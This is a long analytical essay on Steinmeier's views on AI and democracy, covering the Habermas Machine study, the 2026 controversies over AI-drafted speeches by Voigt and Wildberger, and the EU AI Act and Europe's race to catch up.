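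German administrative law already recognizes the difference. An authority may leave an administrative decision entirely to a machine only if a law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or room for evaluation. Courts can also overturn a decision if the official had discretion but never used it, for example because he wrongly thought he was bound. An official who treats a recommendation as an order comes close to making that mistake. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a computed credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it, even though the bank formally decides. That ruling protects individuals against decisions about them, but it would not help parents challenge a school plan.

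It is doubtful that people can supervise such systems at all. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies and concluded from the available research that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies require. Green feared that a nominal human check makes bad systems look acceptable. The council would do better if it asked for both plans, saw the price, heard the parents and wrote down its own reasons. This takes time, and the council will sometimes overrule a recommendation that was better than its own idea. Steinmeier did not mention these drawbacks.

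### Algocracy and the Habermas Machine

Steinmeier concluded from his arguments that he did not see AI ending democracy. This doesn't follow, because AI may still end up making decisions even if it cannot give them legitimacy. He half admitted this when he said that authoritarian and "libertarian-technocratic" forces saw the matter quite differently, and that liberal democracies therefore had to be unambiguous.

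In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher described how democracies could become algocracies, in which algorithms structure public decisions and limit what people can contribute to them. His argument adapts David Estlund's discussion of rule by experts. If algorithms reach better results than people, there is a strong reason to rely on them. But a legitimate procedure must also let citizens understand and take part in it, and they cannot follow the reasoning of complex systems. Danaher considered both resisting the algorithms and accommodating them through human review and other kinds of partnership, but he thought neither was likely to succeed without giving up other things people value about public decisions.

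Steinmeier's argument holds no matter how capable the machines are, but the threat Danaher describes grows as they improve. A council needs no excuse to overrule a mediocre adviser, but it will have to explain itself each time it overrules a system with a record of being right, and after a few years it may stop overruling the system. Danaher's pessimism seems better founded than Steinmeier's confidence, at least where officials are short of time.

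AI can also help people deliberate without deciding for them. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, at whose memorial Steinmeier spoke in 2026. The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five. Each participant wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several possible group statements, a second model predicted how each participant would rank them, and the system chose one by simulated vote. Participants then criticized the winning statement, and the system revised it.

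Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points on average, and the researchers obtained similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample. The successful statements kept to the majority's position but included dissenters' objections. This result counts against Steinmeier's description of what AI does, because he had listed taking in dissent among the features that distinguish democracy from automated decisions. Responsibility still rests with people, as he argued, because the participants judged every statement.

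The human mediators were other participants, not professionals, and 56 percent is a modest lead over amateurs. The participants also never talked to one another, whereas for Habermas deliberation meant people giving each other reasons and having to respond to them. In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues argued that such systems might ease the conflict between wide participation, equality and serious discussion, but said much empirical and technical work remained.

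People may also not want to take part in deliberations that use AI. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch ran a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. Respondents were less willing to join a deliberation when they read that AI would facilitate it, and they expected it to be of lower quality. The communication scholar Miriam Meckel was more hopeful, arguing in Deutschlandfunk's *KI als Chance für eine bessere und transparentere Demokratie* (2026) that AI could make democracy more accessible, direct and pragmatic. Steinmeier could welcome easier access, but more direct democracy fits less well with his view that the great public questions belong to institutions.

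### What Voigt and Wildberger did

In June 2026 the debate turned from political decisions to whether politicians' words were their own. FragDenStaat, a German transparency portal, had run texts by Mario Voigt, the minister-president of Thuringia, through a program that estimates whether AI wrote them. *Unendlich leer* (Gärtner, 2026) quotes the portal's conclusion that AI had apparently written most of the text in a large share of his speeches and articles. The program rated one speech, for the victims of National Socialism, at 100 percent. Voigt gave that speech on 29 January 2025, according to *KI-Vorwürfe gegen Mario Voigt* (Walsroder Zeitung, 2026).

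Such a rating is inferred from style, and German memorial speeches were full of stock phrases long before 2022. Two other pieces of evidence don't depend on the program. osna.fm's *Top Politicians Defend Use of AI in Speeches and Administration* reported that Voigt's chancellery had already admitted that AI altered an article he published with Sven Schulze, his colleague in Saxony-Anhalt. A guest article in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ) under Voigt's name attributed quotations to three scholars, but FragDenStaat could find none of them in the scholars' books or online articles. Juerss's *Should AI be used in the German parliament?* mistakenly places these false quotations in a speech. The newspaper deleted the article, according to von Eisenhart Rothe's *»FAZ« löscht Gastbeitrag von Mario Voigt wegen KI-Verdacht* (2026).

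Voigt defended himself by saying that AI had long been part of modern communication. He told the *Tagesspiegel* that his chancellery naturally prepared speeches and that he would not blame anyone for using AI on particular passages. He also said that he wrote almost all his speeches himself, which is hard to reconcile with his other remarks, and he would not discuss the speeches in question. By 30 June he had announced that he would change how he used AI, according to ntv's *Mario Voigt will seinen Umgang mit KI ändern* (2026).

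The evidence about Karsten Wildberger, the federal digital minister, is firmer, because his ministry confirmed that he used AI. Schach's *»Das komfortable Gefühl einer in sich stimmigen Erzählung«* (2026), published in *Die Zeit* on 13 June, reported that AI had apparently written large parts of several of his speeches and articles. The newspaper checked 30 speeches with the detection program Pangram, which classed one as entirely AI-written and seven as noticeably AI-assisted, according to a second-hand summary in Ferra.ru's *Главу Минцифры Германии уличили в частом использовании ИИ для речей* (2026). The ministry replied that a human always checks the final text and takes responsibility for it.

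Members of the Left party then put questions to the government. In their preamble, printed with the answer in Bundesregierung (2026), they noted that four of the suspect speeches were to the Bundestag and that the ministry had not told newspapers about the AI in Wildberger's guest articles. The FAZ, whose rules exclude AI-generated text from original contributions, removed one of the articles from its website. *Handelsblatt* took down another while it checked. The party members also noted that the ministry had earlier said, in reply to a freedom of information request, that Wildberger had so far used no chatbots as minister. Perhaps his staff wrote the prompts, or he began using chatbots later.

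The government's answer of 31 July did not clear this up. The government said that AI may help with speeches and articles as long as "content and responsibility lie with the human", and that text checked by a human normally needs no label. Asked which speeches AI had helped with and which model and prompts were used, it replied that prompts were usually intermediate results of internal work and that it had no further information. This may not matter much for a speech, but if a ministry kept no better records of a decision, nobody could review that decision in the sense Steinmeier demanded.

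By the standard of 2023, Wildberger did nothing wrong if he checked his texts, since he can then answer for them. His failure to tell the newspapers is a separate fault. Voigt's FAZ article fails even the undemanding 2023 standard, because nobody checked the quotations properly. An expert in Die Zeit's *«Schlechtes Handwerk»* (2026) called the Voigt case bad craftsmanship, which is about right for the article but seems too mild for the memorial speech, if AI wrote it.

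### The ghostwriter objection

Steinmeier's office set a stricter standard. Its statement of 23 June asked that a human being answer for the text and that the text also express "human individuality, reason, reflection, and critical judgment", as osna.fm translated it. The government's answer five weeks later allowed AI drafting, which the president's office forbids its own speechwriters. Both called AI a tool that must not replace human judgment, so that phrase evidently does little to settle whether AI drafting is acceptable.

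The obvious objection is that politicians have always read out other people's words. Gärtner says the texts that staff hand to a minister-president are like a packed lunch, and Steinmeier's speeches also begin as staff drafts. If Steinmeier can take responsibility for a sentence that an official wrote, the objection goes, Wildberger can do the same for one that a model wrote.

One possible reply is that a speechwriter can tell the president that a passage is false or cowardly and, as a last resort, resign. A model can also criticize a draft if asked, and Juerss reports that Peter Sprong, head of the German-language speechwriters' association, recommends using it that way. But a model has no stake in whether the president listens. This reply supports keeping people in the drafting process but hardly justifies a ban on every AI-written sentence.

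Siepmann argues on grounds of authenticity that politicians who let a machine write their speeches lose some legitimacy. Citizens elect representatives partly for their minds and characters, she says, and speeches show them what these are like. Taken literally, her argument would also apply to most speeches by German heads of government since 1949, because speechwriters drafted them. She also asks why anyone should believe that such politicians won't soon outsource decisions too. The suspicion is fair, but nobody has shown that Voigt or Wildberger outsourced any decisions.

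The best defence of the office's rule is that drafting is often how people find out what they think. Officials who argue over a paragraph with the departments concerned have considered the matter before the president speaks, but if a model produces the paragraph and a tired official approves it, perhaps nobody has. Markwardt (2026), in *Die Macht der Computer und die Ohnmacht der Politik*, similarly describes the danger as politics outsourcing its thinking, and reports that leading politicians' speechwriters have long been writing with AI. The rule therefore rests on a claim about how offices work, which the 2023 argument about responsibility doesn't supply. Careful officials could let AI draft and still think the matter through, though every day they would have to resist the convenience of simply approving the draft.

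Memorial speeches are a special case because sincerity is much of their purpose. Voigt described survivors' eyes as "leer und zugleich unendlich tief" (empty and at the same time infinitely deep). A human ghostwriter might have met a survivor, or at least have been ashamed to invent the look in a survivor's eyes.

### Letters to the president

In the summer of 2024, Blog der Republik reported that Steinmeier planned to use chatbots soon in exchanges with the public. Part of the account is hearsay. He reportedly first wanted to know whether his office should feed the system only his speeches, interviews and publications, whether it could stop the system from producing false quotations, and whether it would have to tell people that AI had written the reply. The office was leaning towards open labelling but worried that citizens might then lose interest in writing.

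The office receives around 5,000 requests and complaints a year and has about 220 employees, or about 23 letters per employee. The plan would save little time, and people who write to a president presumably hope that a person will read the letter. It is unclear whether the plan went any further. The June 2026 statement rules out AI drafting for speeches and greetings but leaves open whether AI may answer letters.

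## Who should set the rules for AI

In his June 2023 speech Steinmeier also pointed out that nobody had elected AI or the companies that operate it. A few minutes later he called for an ethical and legal framework with effective standards and supervisory bodies. He did not connect the two remarks, but together they suggest this argument:

1. Rules that bind a whole society need the authority of the people who have to live with them.
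2. In a democracy, that authority comes from elections and public procedures.
3. Nobody elected AI or the companies that run it.
4. So elected institutions must set the rules for AI.

Steinmeier also has to show that some decisions by AI companies amount to rules for other people, since nobody minds that bakers, who make no such rules, are unelected. A few of these decisions plainly do. When a company decides which political questions its chatbot will refuse, or how it describes a disputed war, it decides for millions of people at once. Customers can switch to a competitor, but many people read the chatbot's text second-hand and never agreed to any terms of use.

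Steinmeier set liberal democracies against authoritarian and "libertarian-technocratic" forces but did not name either. The authoritarian side presumably includes Russia and China, whose disinformation campaigns and surveillance he criticized a year later. "Libertarian-technocratic" fits people who trust engineers and markets more than parliaments. The investor Peter Thiel, for example, wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. The "minimal state", which Steinmeier did not expect, is the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that protects people from force, theft and fraud and does little else.

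The label fits the leading AI companies of 2023 less well, because some of them were asking for regulation. That May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models.

### The developers' warnings

Twelve days before Steinmeier's speech, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. He was probably thinking of this statement when he said that developers' warnings of potentially uncontrollable risks at least deserved attention, whatever their motives.

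That is a reasonable way to treat a warning, since a danger can be real even if a company profits from talking about it. The companies' motives matter more when they also propose rules, because a licence costs a large developer little and may keep a small one out of the market. Steinmeier did not discuss the rules the developers were asking for.

Steinmeier has said little about loss of control since. In 2024 he quoted Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who wrote in *The Coming Wave* that our future depends on these technologies and is also endangered by them. Much of the book is about whether anyone can contain them. Steinmeier then asked who decides what the future looks like, and the dangers he described were propaganda, manipulation and surveillance. At Lindau in June 2026 he called it decisive that people keep control, but he did not explain how they might lose it.

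This gap makes his call for rules less definite than it sounds. Labels may help if the danger is fake pictures, but a system that its makers cannot control needs tests before release and someone with the power to stop it.

### "Made in Europe"

In the 2024 speech Steinmeier listed who might decide the future: tech giants, start-ups, markets, authoritarian regimes or democratic societies. He answered that Europe urgently needed common rules. He praised the EU AI Act, which the EU published two days later, as extensive and quick, and said its answers were not final but showed the direction. He was convinced that "made in Europe" could become a seal of quality and stand for a path between pure data capitalism and autocratic surveillance. He said Europe could set standards worldwide if it got the framework right.

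"Quick" overstates the EU's speed, since the Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The first draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, and legislators wrote most of those rules after ChatGPT's release. The hope of setting worldwide standards is hard to reconcile with the argument that elected lawmakers should make the rules, because Kenyans and Canadians did not elect the European Parliament. Steinmeier could reply that EU law covers only what companies offer or use in Europe, and that companies choose whether to apply it elsewhere.

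He also mentioned proposals for a common European media platform that would reduce dependence on American and Chinese algorithms. It would be organized *öffentlich-rechtlich*, like Germany's public broadcasters, which households pay for and which are meant to be independent of the government. A public institution would then compete with the companies instead of regulating them. Steinmeier was cautious, noting that the idea was more than ten years old and leaving it to his guests to judge whether it was realistic. The main difficulty is probably attracting users, since people use the platforms where other people already are. With few users, a public platform would have little effect on public debate, even if its algorithm were excellent.

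### The AI Act and its delays

The Act sorts AI mostly by how much harm it could do. Apart from the labelling duties, it works roughly like this:

| Kind of AI | Examples | Main requirements | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Social scoring, seriously harmful manipulation | A ban | February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | The models behind ChatGPT | Documentation and a summary of training data | August 2025 |
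| High-risk uses | Sorting job applications, assessing credit | Risk management, records, human oversight | December 2027 |
| Safety parts of regulated products | Lifts, medical devices | As for high-risk uses | August 2028 |
| Most other AI | Spam filters | Few duties | |

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and its developer must assess and reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply and lists loss of control among four risks that developers have to examine. So the law Steinmeier praised deals with the uncontrollable risks that he has hardly discussed. The European Commission supervises these models, while national authorities supervise most other systems.

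The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards were not ready, and the EU adopted the later dates in the table.

Germany was late as well. Member states had until August 2025 to name their supervisors, but the Bundestag did not debate the bill until March 2026. The bill gives most of this work to the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telephone and electricity networks. Wildberger, who presented it, said that AI was no ordinary tool because it reasons, plans and acts. Steinmeier had called it a tool, "no more and no less". Wildberger's description makes the stronger case for supervision, though he himself worried that slow rules drive founders abroad.

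In April 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz pushed to exempt industrial AI from the Act. Industrial AI includes software that controls a production line or predicts when a bearing will fail. junge Welt's *Der Kanzler und das KI-»Korsett«* reported that Gunther Kegel, head of the electrical industry association ZVEI, called additional laws for such systems unnecessary for now. Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, threatened to put most of a planned billion euros of AI investment into the United States and China unless the Act changed.

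Manufacturers have a fair point, because other EU laws already cover the safety of many of their products. Steinmeier could probably accept some exemption without contradicting himself, since software that monitors bearings has little effect on public debate. Busch's threat is a harder problem for him, because an unelected European company is trying to influence the rules by deciding where to invest.

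### Slowing down or catching up

In mid-September 2026, large AI companies were publicly pressing for slower development, while US President Donald Trump stressed America's leading role and dismissed safety warnings, according to Deutschlandfunk's *US-Präsident Trump weist Sicherheitsbedenken zu Künstlicher Intelligenz zurück* (2026). *Weniger Tempo bei KI* (2026) reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, sided against Trump. A day later, Euronews' *Kann die EU KI wirklich bremsen, trotz von der Leyens Versprechen?* (2026) questioned whether the EU could slow AI at all.

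The German government was sceptical of the companies' proposal (*Bundesregierung gegen Drosselung der KI-Entwicklung in Europa*, 2026) but said it took the warnings very seriously (Deutschlandfunk, *Bundesregierung*, 2026). Thomas Jarzombek, a state secretary in the digital ministry, thought Europe had concentrated too much on regulation. In Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Staatssekretär*, he described the United States and China as the players and Europe, which had no comparably powerful models, as "between moderator and playing field". He said the AI Act's very complicated rules had not brought developers to Europe. This directly challenges Steinmeier's seal of quality, although a safety law can be worth having even if it does not attract developers.

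The dispute is awkward for the argument that elections give leaders the right to set the rules, because the unelected companies wanted restraint and the elected president refused it. By that argument, Trump was entitled to decide for Americans even if he decided badly, since elections determine who may make the rules but do not guarantee good ones. The argument gives him no authority over Europeans, who elected neither him nor the board of OpenAI.

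Steinmeier's next major speech, on the Day of German Unity on 3 October 2026, was about defending democracy and touched on AI only through social media. In passages reproduced in the local blog Hamelner Bote's *Die Rede des Bundespräsidenten zum 03. Oktober 2026* (2026), he complained of shrill emotion and of confusion over whether a human or a machine is writing, or a citizen or a bot is posting. The blog introduced its quotations with a complaint about the platforms of tech billionaires, but that phrase is the blog's own. Steinmeier spoke of media moguls, meaning those of the Weimar Republic, who had given the republic's enemies a stage. The dpa report in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Steinmeier warnt* mentions neither rules for AI nor any AI company.

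On 1 November, Steinmeier said that Europe cannot say no to AI and must catch up with the United States and China if it wants a say in regulating it. Neither the dpa-AFX summary nor *Steinmeier nennt KI Technologiefrage des 21. Jahrhunderts* reports him taking a side in the September dispute.

Steinmeier's condition that Europe catch up changes his position. In 2023 he based the right to make rules on elections, but he now seems to think the ability to make them depends on industrial strength. The two ideas are compatible, because a parliament can have the right to regulate a company without being able to enforce its rules. But if Europe fails to catch up, its citizens will still have the right to govern themselves, and Steinmeier will need to find another way for them to exercise it.

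### Do rules need a domestic industry?

*AI power play* (Batista Cabanas and Heinz, 2026) put the number of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products, at 40 for the United States, 15 for China and three for Europe. These counts do not reflect the quality of the models, but the order of the three is undisputed.

Several others in Germany share Steinmeier's conclusion. The economics minister Katherina Reiche wrote in the foreword to Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz's *Abschlussbericht* that Germany could watch others set the standards or help write the rules. ATHENE's *Cybernation Deutschland KI Roadmap* (2025) argued that whoever controls the most advanced models and their basic training determines the rules of the digital world. Developers do set the rules for what a model does by default, but that does not automatically give them control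 over the rules legislatures set for what anyone may sell.

In the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in the country. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data. Italy had no rival to ChatGPT, but it had power over OpenAI because the company had customers there. The AI Act relies on the same power, because it applies to foreign companies that offer their systems in the EU. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also signed the voluntary code for general-purpose models. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still binds it.

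So a country can make binding rules without its own AI industry. But its threat to exclude a product probably works only if it can manage without that product, which becomes harder once hospitals and ministries depend on it. Kaufmann (2026), in *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*, accordingly described access to AI models as a matter of national security as well as economic autonomy. Control over market access also gives Europe little power over a model that an American company uses only inside its own laboratories, where some of the uncontrollable risks may arise.

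The agency's verb, *mitbestimmen*, supports this weaker reading. It means to share in a decision, and Europe already makes its own laws. If Steinmeier meant international rules, he has a better case, because the United States and China could offer to limit their most powerful models and Europe would have little to offer in return. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, similarly advised the EU to strengthen its own capacities if it wants to keep its regulatory influence, but also recommended more international partnerships.

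### Can Europe catch up and hold back?

The day after Steinmeier's remarks, Merz called for both speed and caution. *Bundesregierung wirbt für Tempo im KI-Wettlauf* (2026) reported that he wanted Germany and Europe to move faster. *Merz* (2026) reported that he saw no reason to rush regardless of the consequences and that he said human values must guide AI. These statements probably don't settle much, since most politicians would agree with both.

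Catching up in AI conflicts with slowing its development if catching up means training models as powerful as the American ones. A European laboratory that is behind has a reason to skip a month of safety tests, and every new competitor makes a pause harder to agree on. The conflict is much smaller if catching up means using AI well, building data centres and training enough experts. In his 2024 speech, Steinmeier leaned towards the second meaning, asking for research, faster application and a better economic environment for bringing inventions to market. That is the nearest he has come to addressing the conflict. He could add that a slowdown by the leaders would narrow the gap, though they would hardly agree to one that let Europe overtake them.

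A motion in the Bundestag also argues that the right policy can strengthen competitiveness and the protection of fundamental rights at the same time. It calls for spending at least 100 billion euros over the coming years on AI and what it requires. Money can pay for testing as well as computers, but someone must still decide what to do when a test delays a product.

Catching up also has a domestic drawback that Steinmeier has not mentioned. A European AI champion would be as unelected as OpenAI, and it would have factories, employees and access to ministers. Busch's threat suggests how it might use them. Steinmeier's own example from Weimar raises the same concern. The media mogul he most likely had in mind, Alfred Hugenberg, was a German who owned newspapers and a film company, led a nationalist party and joined Hitler's first cabinet. A domestic industry may help Europe against foreign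 companies, but the argument that unelected companies should not set the rules applies to domestic ones too, and rules for them may be harder to pass.

### Who understands the models?

Even a determined legislature has to know what it is regulating. Regulators depend on developers for most of what they know about how a model was trained, what it did in internal tests and what the developers plan to release next. The AI Act does not remove this dependence, because private standards bodies write most of its technical standards, and company experts do much of the drafting. When an elected parliament requires "appropriate" accuracy, unelected engineers may therefore decide what that means.

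In 2024 Steinmeier said that political elites and public administrations must keep up with the technology, and that neither developers nor governments nor civil society could manage the task alone. Cooperation is sensible, but it doesn't help when a company has a reason to withhold information. Oversight in such cases would require public experts with access to the models. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand documents and to evaluate general-purpose models itself, but whether this works depends on the Commission's ability to hire experts when companies pay far more.

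Steinmeier has left most of the practical questions to others. He asked for effective standards but didn't say what they should require, and he asked for supervisory bodies but didn't say whether they should be able to stop a model's release. He has not said how far Europe must catch up with the United States before it has a say, or which rules it should then argue for. A president without a ministry can fairly leave the details to parliament, but the power to stop a release is more than a detail. Without it, the public institutions he wants could only fine a company after the harm was done.
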